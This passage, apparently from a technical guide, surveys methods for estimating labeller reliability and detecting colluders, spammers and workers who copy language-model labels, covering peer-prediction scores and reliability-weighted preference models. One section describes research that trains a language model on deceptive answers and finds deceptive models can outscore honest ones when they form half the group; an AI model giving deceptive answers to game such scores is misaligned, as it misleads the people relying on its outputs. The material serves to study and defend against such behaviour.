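The penalties detect conflict but don't estimate anyone's error rate. *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (Kleindessner and Awasthi, 2018) estimates error rates for all labellers, including colluders, provided that slightly more than half of the labellers are honest.

They add a term for collusion to the product rule. Let *e*<sub>i</sub> be the probability that labeller *i* gets a particular item wrong, which for an adversary may change from item to item. In the notation used earlier, where *r* is twice a labeller's accuracy minus 1, their equation becomes

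E[*y*<sub>i</sub> × *y*<sub>j</sub>] = *r*<sub>i</sub> × *r*<sub>j</sub> + 4 Cov(*e*<sub>i</sub>, *e*<sub>j</sub>).

The covariance is positive when two labellers tend to get the same items wrong. It is zero if either of them has the same error rate on every item, because a constant doesn't vary. The original product rule therefore holds between an honest labeller with a fixed error rate and anyone else, including a colluder, so only pairs of adversaries can break it.

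The algorithm uses this to test one group of three labellers at a time:

1. It assumes that the three are honest and calculates their reliabilities with the three-labeller formula.
2. It uses these to work out everyone else's reliability.
3. It subtracts the products of the reliabilities from the observed table, which leaves an estimate of the covariance term for each pair.
4. It accepts the result if enough labellers are better than chance and have covariances close to zero with everybody else.

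For example, suppose seven honest labellers are right 80% of the time and three copiers share a random list. If the algorithm starts from three honest labellers, it calculates a reliability of 0.6 for each honest labeller and 0 for each copier. All seven honest labellers then fit the product rule with everyone, while each pair of copiers has 1 left over. If it starts from the three copiers, it calculates a reliability of 1 for each copier and 0 for each honest labeller. Each pair of honest labellers then has 0.36 left over, and only the three copiers fit the rule with everyone, so the algorithm rejects this account because three labellers are too few.

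The method needs at least *n*/2 + 2 of the *n* labellers to be honest, so it can handle up to 3 adversaries among 10 labellers, or 48 among 100. Kleindessner and Awasthi show that half would not be enough, because the same table can then have two solutions, each with a different half of the crowd as the honest one. Testing every group of three labellers is slow in a large crowd, but a random group has at least a one-in-eight chance of being entirely honest, so testing 35 random groups gives at least a 99% chance of including an entirely honest group.

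The guarantee holds even with many adversaries, but it requires a great deal of data. If the observed agreement rates are accurate to within β, the estimated error rates are accurate to within a constant times β<sup>1/4</sup>. β is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items that two people share, so halving the guaranteed error takes 256 times as many shared items. It takes only four times as many under the guarantee of Bonald and Combes, who assume that everyone errs independently. Kleindessner and Awasthi's guarantee is for the worst case, and they report that their method clearly outperformed existing ones on simulated and real data with adversaries.

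The honest labellers must also have a fixed error rate. If several of them get the same hard items wrong, their covariances are no longer zero, and the algorithm could mistake shared difficulty for collusion.

### When few labellers share items

Ma and Olshevsky (2020) point out in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* that this guarantee needs most people to label most items, which is rare in crowdsourcing. Their method needs only enough overlap in the items people label to connect them through many different partners.

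Each partner provides a separate estimate of a labeller's reliability, equal to the pair's average product divided by the partner's own reliability. The method discards the *F* highest and *F* lowest of these estimates, averages the rest, and repeats this for every labeller until the estimates converge. It works with absolute values, so it determines afterwards which labellers are better than chance and which are worse. If no labeller has more than *F* adversaries among their partners, any false estimates the method keeps lie between honest ones, where they do less harm.

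Ma and Olshevsky's proof covers a smaller share of adversaries than Kleindessner and Awasthi's. When labellers are paired at random, the tolerated share is about 1/(2 ln ln *n*), where *n* is the number of labellers. This share falls very slowly as *n* grows, and Ma and Olshevsky calculate that it would still be about 16% with ten billion labellers.

In practice, the method coped with more adversaries. The researchers replaced randomly chosen workers in 17 real datasets with simulated adversaries and compared the method with others, including majority vote and EM. It did best on 16 of the datasets; in the other, the ordinary workers already seemed unreliable. On several large datasets, including RTE, it withstood adversaries who made up about half of the workers. Without added adversaries, other methods were more accurate on some datasets, so this protection can reduce accuracy when nobody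 is attacking.

### Finding people who break the honest pattern

These methods assume that each honest labeller has a single error rate. Traganitis and Giannakis model each honest labeller with a full confusion matrix, so their method also works for labellers who confuse particular classes and for questions with more than two possible answers.

One method starts from the share of items on which each pair of labellers agrees. With *K* possible labels, each honest labeller's confusion matrix has *K*² entries, which the method weights by how common each class is. The agreement rate between two honest labellers is the sum of the products of their corresponding weighted entries. As a result, when there are more than *K*² honest labellers, each one's column in the agreement table can be built by combining the columns of other honest labellers. Agreement among adversaries need not follow this pattern.

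The method first separates the table into a part that follows a simple pattern and a few exceptions, such as the diagonal. It then tries to rebuild each labeller's column from as few other columns as possible, and uses the results to sort the labellers into two groups. Finally, it identifies the honest group by relying on a trusted labeller or assuming that most labellers are honest.

The method keeps the suspects' labels but uses Dawid–Skene to combine them into a single label per item. It then runs Dawid–Skene again on the honest group, counting the combined labels as one additional person. The suspects can still contribute information if the sorting was wrong, but they can no longer outvote everyone else.

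With a trusted labeller, the method in principle needs only slightly more than *K*² honest people for a question with *K* possible labels. If 60 people answer a question with three possible labels, 10 honest people would be enough, even if the other 50 were adversaries. A question with ten possible labels would need more than 100 honest people, however few adversaries there were. If you rely on an honest majority instead of a trusted labeller, adversaries must also make up less than half of the crowd. These adversaries can see the items but not the honest people's labels, unlike the adversaries in the penalty method's guarantee.

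Traganitis and Giannakis tested this with 60 simulated labellers, three possible labels and 5,000 items. The adversaries all gave the same wrong answer on half of the items and the correct answer on the other half. The accuracy of ordinary Dawid–Skene quickly fell to about 50% as adversaries were added, because it estimated that they were reliable. The new method identified nearly all of them and remained the most accurate while they were a minority. With one trusted labeller, it also did better than the other methods for most larger shares of adversaries. Adversaries who answer honestly on most items are harder to find.

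The researchers also added simulated adversaries to six real datasets and found similar trends, though accuracy dipped on some datasets when only 10% of labellers were adversaries. They suspect that the sorting step works less well when one group is much smaller than the other. This is a serious weakness for everyday use, since most teams presumably have only a few bad labellers.

In these tests, the adversaries' share of the workers understates their share of the labels. In RTE, an ordinary worker labelled about 49 of the 800 items, but each simulated adversary labelled about 240. When 10% of the workers were adversaries, they supplied about a third of the labels, and at 20% they supplied more than half. Majority vote may therefore cope with more adversaries than it did in these tests if they each label no more items than an ordinary worker. Limiting how many items one person can label would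 be a simple defence against this kind of attack.

### An honest minority and a few trusted labels

If most labellers are dishonest, the labels can't reveal who is honest. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, explain this with a crowd in which fewer than half of the raters are reliable. A group of adversaries could behave exactly like the reliable raters, except that they shuffle the items and so apply each rating to the wrong item. Both groups would be equally consistent, and the ratings wouldn't show which group had matched its ratings to the right items.

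*Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) gives a general but weak guarantee for learning from such a crowd. It considers workers who are either perfect or adversarial, with each item going to one worker at random. For a simple kind of classifier, the error rate is guaranteed to be at most slightly above the share of adversaries. This is useful when 10% of workers are adversaries, but when 60% are, the guaranteed limit is higher than the 50% error rate of guessing between two labels at random.

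A few trusted labels resolve the ambiguity because you only have to choose between groups of raters. If at least a share α of the raters are reliable, they form one large group that roughly agrees. At most 1/α separate groups of that size can exist, so if one rater in five is reliable, you have at most five groups to check.

Suppose one group's combined labels are right 95% of the time and the other four groups' labels are unrelated to the truth. If you label 20 items yourself and choose the group that matches you best, you will pick the accurate group more than 99% of the time.

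Finding the groups is difficult because two people in a large crowd will rarely have rated any of the same items. Steinhardt and colleagues avoid comparing people directly. Their aim is to select the best items from a large collection, such as the top tenth, and they do it as follows:

1. Each rater scores a random selection of items.
2. An optimisation program estimates which items each rater would put in the top tenth if they had rated everything. It favours items that the rater scored highly, but limits how much these lists can differ across the crowd, so reliable raters fill in one another's gaps.
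3. You rate some random items yourself, after everyone else has finished so that adversaries can't react to your choices.
4. The program keeps the share α of lists that best match your ratings, averages them, and selects the final items from the average.

The reliable raters may be harsher or more lenient than you, as long as they rank the items in roughly the same order and make independent errors. The others may collude in any way and may fully know how the reliable raters behave.

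Steinhardt and colleagues prove that the work needed from each person doesn't depend on the number of raters, provided the number of items grows no faster than the number of raters. If α is the share of raters who are reliable, β is the share of items you want to select, and ε is the loss of average quality you will accept, it is enough for each rater's workload to grow in proportion to 1/(β × α³ × ε⁴). The number of items you need to rate yourself grows in proportion to ln(1/(αβε)) / (β × ε²).

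These expressions leave out constants, so they don't give actual numbers of ratings, but they do show how the two requirements compare. With one reliable rater in five, a target of the top tenth and an acceptable loss of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the first comes to 12.5 million and the second to about 6,200. Halving the share of reliable raters multiplies the first by eight and barely changes the second. The researchers think the requirement for raters is probably higher than necessary. As it stands, the theorem shows that an honest minority can be enough in principle, but it doesn't show that a real crowd could supply the ratings needed.

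### Using information about the people

Outside information about the labellers can also help. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) deals with the similar problem of finding scientific reviewers who coordinate their scores when the organisers have no suspects. Checking every group is impractical, since even 50 reviewers can form more than a million billion groups.

The method first clusters reviewers with similar research interests or institutional ties, on the theory that colluders need something in common to organise themselves. It then measures how far each cluster's scores depart from the expected scores, and removes people from the most suspicious clusters one at a time to separate colluders from innocent colleagues.

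Crowdsourcing platforms have less information about their workers' interests and employers, and workers who have never met can copy from the same source. Workers with a shared background can also agree without colluding, so a suspicious cluster is a reason to inspect the work before withholding anyone's pay.

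## Peer-prediction scores and labels copied from a language model

Labellers who copy from the same language model can fool these methods just as colluders do. But anyone can query the model, unlike colluders' secret list of answers, so whoever commissioned the labels can give it the same items. One way to use its answers builds on peer prediction, a family of scores that reward labellers when their reports are informative about others' reports.

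### Paying for a forecast instead of a match

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) introduced peer prediction, a way to pay people for honest reviews that nobody can check. In the paper's example, half of all products are high quality. Buyers have a good experience with 85% of the high-quality products and 45% of the others.

Suppose you have just had a bad experience with a product. The product is now more likely to be a poor one, but the next buyer still has a 54% chance of a good experience. If your pay depends on matching the next buyer's review, you will do better by lying and answering "good".

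Miller and colleagues remove this temptation by turning each review into a forecast of the next one. The forecast gives the next buyer a 54% chance of answering "good" if you answer "bad", and a 71% chance if you answer "good". Your score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the next buyer's actual answer. If the next buyer is honest, your expected score after a bad experience is −0.69 if you tell the truth and −0.75 if you lie.

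The leave-one-out score uses the same kind of logarithm to measure how well other people's labels predict yours, whereas this score measures how well your label predicts someone else's.

The method has two weaknesses. Whoever runs it must know the probabilities in advance, and people can score higher by not doing the task. If every buyer answers "good" regardless of the product, each scores ln 0.71 = −0.34, while honest buyers average about −0.63. A buyer who starts telling the truth while the others keep answering "good" can only lower their own score.

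### Subtracting the agreement that would happen anyway

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, solve both problems for two-way labels by using several items. Two people who answer "no disorder" every time agree about passage 1, but the first person's label for passage 1 also matches the second person's label for passage 2. People who read the passages agree more often about the same passage than across different ones. The score is therefore

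score = P(same label for the same item) − P(same label for two different items).

Suppose one patient in ten has the disorder, and you compare each labeller with a peer who correctly labels 80% of sick patients and 80% of healthy ones.

| Labeller | Agreement on the same passage | Agreement across different passages | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, right 80% of the time | 68% | 61.5% | 0.065 |
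| Always answers "no disorder" | 74% | 74% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Inverting, right 20% of the time | 32% | 38.5% | −0.065 |

The honest labeller agrees with the peer when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Each answers "disorder" on 26% of passages, so their labels for two different passages match with probability 0.26² + 0.74² = 0.615. The constant labeller has the highest raw agreement in the table but a score of zero. Anyone who ignores the passages will score zero on average, because their labels match the peer's equally often whether the peer read the same passage or a different one.

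These are averages, and scores from small samples vary a lot around them. With a single peer and 100 passages, chance typically moves the coin-tosser's score by about 0.04 in either direction, even if you average over every pair of different passages. That is large compared with the honest labeller's expected score of 0.065. With 1,000 passages, this variation falls to about 0.014.

For binary labels coded as +1 and −1, the score is half the covariance that Parisi and colleagues used to rank labellers, so, like that covariance, it can't show whether everybody has reversed every label.

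Dasgupta and Ghosh intended the score to determine labellers' pay. Labellers would not know which items earn credit and which determine the deduction. Assuming that anyone who makes an effort is right at least half the time, they prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to change, and that no other equilibrium pays anyone more.

### Correlated agreement

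Counting only exact matches can reward misreporting when there are more than two labels. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, give the example of essays graded from 1 to 5. If one grader gives an essay a 1, another grader becomes more likely to give it a 2. The graders could then raise their own scores by agreeing to report every 2 as a 1.

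This problem is common in practice. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students had given one another on 104 questions in online courses. Exact matching is safe if one student's grade makes every different grade less likely from a second student grading the same work. That was true of only about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and of none with more.

Their remedy, correlated agreement, changes what counts as a match. For every pair of labels *a* and *b*, it compares how often two people give that pair to the same item with how often they would do so by chance:

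Δ(*a*, *b*) = P(*a*, *b*) − P(*a*) × P(*b*).

A pair counts as a match if Δ is positive. A 1 and a 2 from two graders can therefore count as a match, which removes the reason to merge them. As before, labellers earn credit for matches on the same item and lose it for matches across different items.

In the rare-disorder example, two honest labellers both answer "disorder" on 10% of passages. Chance alone would give 6.8%, so the entry of Δ for two answers of "disorder" is 0.032. The entry for two answers of "no disorder" is also 0.032, and the two entries for disagreement are each −0.032. The expected score of an honest pair is the sum of the positive entries, which is again 0.065.

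Every row and column of Δ sums to zero. If a labeller ignores the items, the positive and negative entries therefore cancel, and the labeller's expected score is zero. This holds for any number of labels and whatever the other labeller does.

The score also measures mutual information, the amount that one person's label reveals about another's. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) uses a version that adds the absolute values of all the entries of Δ, which gives 0.13 in the example. Because the entries sum to zero, the expected score of an honest pair is always half this total.

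The link to mutual information explains why labellers can't raise their expected scores by tampering with honest labels. Changing some answers at random, or merging two grades into one, cannot make a labeller's labels more informative about anyone else's. But mutual information doesn't distinguish a labeller who inverts every label from an honest one, whereas Dasgupta and Ghosh's score does if the peer is honest.

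If you don't know which entries of Δ are positive, you can estimate them from the labels. Shnayder and colleagues split the items in half and use each half to decide what counts as a match in the other, so nobody's labels for an item affect the rule that scores it. The number of items their guarantee requires grows with the cube of the number of possible labels.

### Why copied labels score well

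Peer-prediction scores assume that the only thing two labellers can both observe about an item is what they were asked to judge. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, pointed out that students who grade essays can also see at a glance how long each essay is. If they all give long essays high grades, they will agree perfectly without reading anything. Because their grades still vary from essay to essay, subtracting the agreement between grades given to different essays does not remove this agreement.

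Gao and colleagues prove that no score can rule this out if it uses only the reports and no prior knowledge of how honest reports behave, because it cannot distinguish the signal you want from one that is easier to obtain. They recommend comparing some reports with those of a trusted evaluator. They also show that a simpler scheme needs fewer trusted evaluations than a large group of peer-prediction methods. It pays people for agreeing with the trusted evaluator on a random share of items and pays a flat rate for the rest.

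Language models have made this problem much more serious because their answers are easy to obtain, consistent and often sensible. The contractors who lost their jobs for using AI, according to 404 Media, could easily have agreed with one another. Suppose two labels are equally common, honest people and a model are each right 80% of the time, and the model always gives the same answer to the same question. The expected score is 0.18 for two honest people or for an honest person and a copier, but 0.5 for two copiers. If a fifth of the crowd copies, the copiers average 0.24 and the honest people 0.18.

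### Comparing people where the model gives the same answer

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, remove the model's contribution by labelling the items with a model and then calculating correlated agreement separately within each group of items that the model labelled the same way. Someone who copies the model gives every item in a group the same label, and so scores zero. Honest labellers notice things that the model missed, so their labels still agree more on the same item than across different items.

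This table shows how the scores in the example change.

| Pair | Plain score | Score within groups |
|---|---|---|
| Two honest people | 0.18 | 0.115 |
| An honest person and a copier | 0.18 | 0 |
| Two copiers | 0.50 | 0 |

The honest pair's score falls because some of their agreement was about things the model also got right.

Let *z* be the model's label for an item. The table Δ now has a separate version for each value of *z*:

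Δ(*a*, *b* | *z*) = P(*a*, *b* | *z*) − P(*a* | *z*) × P(*b* | *z*).

Let *T*(*a*, *b*, *z*) be 1 if this is positive and 0 otherwise. The score of labeller *i* is

*S*<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(*z*) × average of [*T*(*y*<sub>iq</sub>, *y*<sub>jq</sub>, *z*) − *T*(*y*<sub>iq</sub>, *y*<sub>jq′</sub>, *z*)],

where *q* is an item that labeller *i* labelled, *j* is another person who labelled it, and *q*′ is a different item with the same model label. The algorithm works as follows:

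1. Put the items to a language model and record its label for each one.
2. Pool everyone's labels to estimate which pairs count as a match for each model label. With two-way labels, you can usually skip this step and count only identical labels.
3. For each item that a labeller answered, choose another person at random who also answered it. Add 1 if their labels match.
4. Choose an item at random that this second person answered and to which the model gave the same label. Subtract 1 if the second person's label for it matches the first person's label for the original item.
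5. Average the results for each model label, then combine these averages in proportion to how common each model label is.

Real models don't give identical answers every time, so a copier's labels may still match other copiers' labels, or honest people's, in ways that your own run of the model doesn't explain. Zhang and colleagues therefore need a condition. They measure the information that two sets of labels share beyond the model's label *Z* as

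*I*(*A*; *B* | *Z*) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(*z*) × Σ<sub>a,b</sub> |Δ(*a*, *b* | *z*)|.

The expected score of an honest pair is half this amount. The condition requires *I* to be larger for two people than for either a person and a model or two runs of a model. In other words, once the model's label is known, people's labels must have more in common with one another than copiers' labels have with anyone's.

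Zhang and colleagues prove that, if the condition holds and the rule for matches is correct, labellers in an honest crowd have higher expected scores than labellers who copy or guess on some of their items. In a mixed crowd, the condition guarantees that honest labellers outscore copiers on average if copiers make up no more than half the crowd. When copiers are the majority, they are mostly compared with one another.

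The proof doesn't cover people who do the work and then combine their own answer with the model's, for example by answering "toxic" if either answer is "toxic". Such strategies can be ruled out only if the model's label removes nearly all the correlation between copiers' answers, and in the tests it did not. Zhang and colleagues think catching every kind of cheating may take many checks against correct answers.

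### How well the conditioned score finds copiers

The researchers used two collections of real labels. One contained 3,459 comments on political news from Twitter, YouTube and Reddit. Five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers had judged whether each comment was hateful, offensive or toxic. The other contained 10,461 comparisons between two chatbot answers, each rated on a five-point scale by two ordinary labellers and two experts from Prolific.

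They treated all the original labellers as honest and replaced some of them with three kinds of simulated cheater:

- Copiers submitted a language model's label for every item.
- Random labellers drew each label according to how common it was in the dataset.
- Biased labellers gave the most common label 90% of the time and a random one otherwise.

Copiers made up 0% to 20% of the workers, and the shares of the other two kinds each varied at random over the same range. The next table shows the detector's average AUC when the copiers used GPT-4. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen honest labeller scores better than a randomly chosen cheater.

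| Labels | Raw agreement | Correlated agreement | EM | Conditioned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Offensive | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Toxic | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Preferences | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

Conditioning on the model's label raised AUC much more than correlated agreement did for preferences, but by only 0.01 to 0.02 for the other three kinds of label. It was also much more dependable on preferences: in the worst tenth of trials, its AUC was 0.77 or lower, while that of correlated agreement was 0.43 or lower, which is worse than ranking people at random.

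GPT-4 is the most favourable case for the method on preferences. With the four other models, EM did as well or better:

| Model that the copiers used | Correlated agreement | EM | Conditioned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

A likely reason is that these models' preferences were less like people's, so labellers who copied them looked like ordinary bad labellers. On the hateful, offensive and toxic labels, the conditioned score usually beat correlated agreement by a wider margin with the same four models than with GPT-4. The margin was between 0.06 and 0.18 in all but one case.

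The best argument for the conditioned score is its worst-case performance, since you seldom know what kind of cheating you face. Its average AUC was at least 0.78 for all twenty combinations of model and label, while the lowest averages were 0.67 for correlated agreement and 0.68 for EM. Zhang and colleagues say EM is often the better choice if you expect only random or biased labellers.

In the main tests, the detector's labels came from the same model and prompt as the copiers' labels, an advantage it may not have in practice. Conditioning on a different model often removed much less of the correlation between copiers. If you don't know which model the copiers used, you can calculate the score with several models and keep each labeller's lowest result. This was the most robust method when the copiers chose at random between two models and the researchers had labels from both. Copiers who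 each use a different model are less of a problem, because they agree less with one another and EM can detect them.

You may not need to run the model on every item. In nearly all the tests, model labels for half the items were enough to beat plain correlated agreement, and sometimes labels for a fifth were enough.

Even with an AUC of 0.85, a cheater outscores an honest labeller 15% of the time. Some of the original workers scored below the average cheater, perhaps because they had difficult items or were also cheating. We also can't tell from a low score whether someone pasted in the model's answers or honestly thinks as the model does.

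### Checking the condition with newer models

The condition failed on preferences, where the method had its largest advantage. Two runs of GPT-4 shared more information beyond what a third run contained (0.256) than two people did (0.225). The detector probably still worked because copiers were at most a fifth of the crowd, so most comparisons were with people, who had more in common with one another than with GPT-4. On toxicity with GPT-3.5, the condition held only narrowly, with 0.167 for two people and 0.161 for two runs of the model.

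All five models are now old, and the more accurate a model is, the less agreement between people remains after conditioning on its label. In the earlier example, raising the model's accuracy from 80% to 95% lowers an honest pair's conditioned score from 0.115 to 0.034. The copiers' score stays at zero, but you would need far more items to distinguish them from honest labellers. Zhang and colleagues add that if models become much better than people at a task, any remaining agreement among people may reflect shared mistakes instead of the truth.

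Anyone using the method should therefore test the condition again for each new model and task. The test requires three runs of the model and labels from at least two people, all on the same items. The people's labels must predate the model or come from a setting where copying from it is impossible, because copied labels would make people look more like the model than they are.

### Scoring language models' own answers

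Peer prediction can also score the answers of language models themselves. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, published in January 2026, give several models the same question. A separate model, called the expert, then estimates how probable one model's answer is, both with and without seeing another's. The model whose answer the expert sees receives

ln P(other answer | this answer) − ln P(other answer).

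This is close to the original score of Miller and colleagues, except that it subtracts how predictable the other answer was to begin with. The expert doesn't need to know which answer is correct.

The researchers first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers, without reference answers, to train it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over low-scoring ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model had only 135 million parameters. Training on the direct verdicts of a judge model with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

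The method's results still depend on how many of the answering models are deceptive and on which model serves as the expert. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four models answering, deceptive models outscored honest ones when they made up at least half the group. In another test, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with an expert of half a billion parameters but −0.16 with one of 7 billion. When the larger model judged the answers directly, the correlation was 0.24. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing the expert by trying several on a small set of questions with known answers.

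## Unreliable raters in preference comparisons

Developers tune chatbots partly on preference data, which records the choices that labellers (often called raters) make between two answers to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to score the chosen answers higher, then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and raises the probability of the chosen answers relative to the rejected ones.

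Bad labels are hard to find in preference comparisons. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, note that very few public datasets have several labels per comparison. Many datasets also omit labeller IDs, so you can't tell which labels came from the same person. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, point out that careful people can legitimately prefer different answers, so an unusual choice isn't necessarily a mistake. You can't identify bad labellers from the finished chatbot either, because its quality depends on everyone's labels together.

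### Rewards and reliabilities

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each answer a reward *r*. The probability that someone prefers answer *a* to answer *b* is σ(*r*<sub>a</sub> − *r*<sub>b</sub>), where σ is the logistic function. The model treats all labellers as interchangeable. A common extension multiplies the reward gap by a reliability β for each labeller *s*:

P(*s* prefers *a* to *b*) = σ(β<sub>s</sub> × (*r*<sub>a</sub> − *r*<sub>b</sub>)).

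For a reward gap of 2, this gives the following probabilities.

| Labeller | Reliability β | Probability of choosing the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 88% |
| Random | 0 | 50% |
| Adversary | −1 | 12% |

Even an ideal labeller picks the worse answer 12% of the time, and 45% of the time if the gap is only 0.2. A reliability of 1 therefore doesn't mean perfect accuracy here, although it did in the product rule for pairs of labellers. The advantage is that mistakes on close calls are likely under this model, so they don't greatly lower a labeller's estimated reliability.

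The labels determine only the product of reliability and reward gap. You could double every reward and halve every reliability, or add 5 to every reward, without changing any probability. Researchers choose the scale and offset by convention, for example by centring the rewards on zero and fixing their typical size. As with the earlier methods, you also can't tell from the labels whether every reward and reliability has the wrong sign. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2019) starts every labeller at a reliability of 1, which amounts to assuming most labellers are trustworthy.

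Their method, HBTL, uses the formula above. An older method, CrowdBT, assumes that each labeller has a probability η of reporting the preference that the Bradley–Terry model generates and otherwise reports the opposite. The two methods treat ideal, random and adversarial labellers identically but differ on mediocre ones. In HBTL, a labeller with a reliability of 0.5 is right 73% of the time when the gap is 2 and 99% when it is 10. In CrowdBT, a labeller with an η of 0.75 is right 69% and 75% of the time for the same gaps. HBTL therefore suits a labeller who has poor judgement but still gets the obvious cases right, while CrowdBT suits one who clicks at random half the time.

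### The BoRaEM algorithm

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, presented a faster way to fit the same model as HBTL in August 2026. Their algorithm, BoRaEM, is a form of expectation-maximisation. It starts everyone at a reliability of 0.8 and repeats these steps:

1. For each comparison, multiply the labeller's current reliability by *d*, the reward of the chosen answer minus the reward of the rejected one. Call the result *u* and calculate the weight κ = tanh(*u*/2) / (2*u*), or 1/4 if *u* is zero. These weights turn the logistic formula into a quadratic one, which is easier to maximise.
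2. Alternate between updating the reliabilities and updating the rewards until both settle. With the rewards fixed, each labeller's new reliability is Σ*d* / (2 × Σκ*d*²). With the reliabilities fixed, the new rewards are the solution to a set of linear equations.
3. Rescale the rewards and reliabilities to the agreed convention.

Suppose a labeller has judged ten pairs, each with a reward gap of 1, and chose the higher-reward answer seven times. Then Σ*d* is 7 − 3 = 4, κ is about 0.24, and the new reliability is 4/4.75 = 0.84. Choosing the higher-reward answer five times would give 0, and three times would give −0.84. The researchers also shrink every estimate towards zero, which has the largest effect on labellers with few labels. This labeller's 0.84 falls to 0.59, but it would fall only to 0.81 for someone with the same success rate over a hundred comparisons.

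Like other versions of EM, the algorithm can stop at a solution that isn't the best overall. Shejole and colleagues prove that the second step gets close to its best possible result, but their proof assumes that all rewards lie between −0.1 and 0.1. In that range, even an ideal labeller picks the better answer at most 55% of the time. The evidence for the algorithm is therefore mainly experimental.

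### Adding spammers and adversaries

The main experiment used 250,249 comparisons in which 4,091 labellers judged which of two photographs showed the older person. The true ages were available for checking. On the original data, the choice of method hardly mattered. BoRaEM ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, HBTL 79.20%, CrowdBT 79.17% and plain Bradley–Terry 79.01%. Two other methods that don't estimate reliability did about as well. BARP, which models bias towards groups of items, scored 79.08%, and Rank Centrality, which ranks items by a random walk between them, scored 78.04%. There was little left to correct because the dataset's creators had already used gold questions to remove spammers.

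Shejole and colleagues then added simulated spammers until they made up 44.4% of the labellers. Some chose at random, some always chose the same side of the screen, and some gave inverted or misleading answers. Each did about as many comparisons as an ordinary labeller. BoRaEM and HBTL stayed the most accurate throughout, followed by CrowdBT, while the accuracy of plain Bradley–Terry, BARP and Rank Centrality fell substantially. In practice, BoRaEM has the advantage of being faster than HBTL, taking 6.6 seconds on the original photographs compared with 83.

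The published results with spammers are plotted as curves, but Jin and colleagues give exact figures for a smaller simulation in which nine labellers compared 20 items. In the adversarial version, three of the nine reversed their preferences. The table shows Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

| Labellers and average comparisons each | Adversaries | Bradley–Terry | CrowdBT | HBTL |
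|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, 304 | None | 0.933 | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| Equally accurate, 304 | A third | 0.725 | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| Three accurate and six poor, 304 | None | 0.836 | 0.928 | 0.930 |
| Three accurate and six poor, 304 | A third | 0.569 | 0.925 | 0.926 |
| Three accurate and six poor, 76 | None | 0.663 | 0.798 | 0.805 |
| Three accurate and six poor, 76 | A third | 0.305 | 0.712 | 0.709 |

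With plenty of comparisons, the adversaries barely affect the rankings from CrowdBT and HBTL, because both methods reverse the adversaries' choices. In plain Bradley–Terry, each adversary cancels out an honest labeller. When each labeller made only 76 comparisons, HBTL's average score fell by about 0.1 and its standard deviation across 100 trials rose from 0.05 to 0.38. About six completely reversed rankings would produce both changes, so HBTL probably reversed the honest labellers' choices instead of the adversaries' in a few trials.

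Estimating reliabilities can also make results worse when there are no adversaries. In simulations with 500 labellers who were all at least as good as random, Shejole and colleagues found that BoRaEM, HBTL and CrowdBT did worse than the simpler methods when each labeller made only a few comparisons.

### When nobody judges the same pair

These experiments estimate a separate reward for each item, so each item has to appear in several comparisons. Chatbot answers are usually new, so a reward model scores them from their content instead. This also makes it possible to compare labellers who have judged entirely different pairs, because the same reward model is fitted to all their choices.

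Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, tested learned estimates of labeller reliability on simulated robots. Four simulated labellers, one of them an adversary, judged separate sets of recordings. On one robot-arm task, a robot trained with the learned reliabilities succeeded about 85% of the time, while one trained on the same labels without them hardly ever succeeded. In a simpler simulation, the method found the correct direction in all 200 runs with three reliable labellers and one adversary, but chose the wrong direction every time with one reliable labeller and three adversaries.

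The results also depended on the initial rewards. The successful runs began with every reward equal, so the first update followed the majority. When the researchers began with large random rewards, the method found the correct direction in only 36% of runs, even with three reliable labellers out of four. They also tested an adversary who reversed some choices and answered the rest honestly. The method gave this labeller little weight instead of reversing the labels, which is sensible, but the low reliability score doesn't reveal the sabotage.

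### Tuning a chatbot with estimated reliabilities

In July 2026, Huang and colleagues incorporated reliability estimates into chatbot tuning. They used two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref contains the same 10,461 comparisons on which Zhang and colleagues tested their conditioned score, and HelpSteer2 contains 11,824 comparisons.

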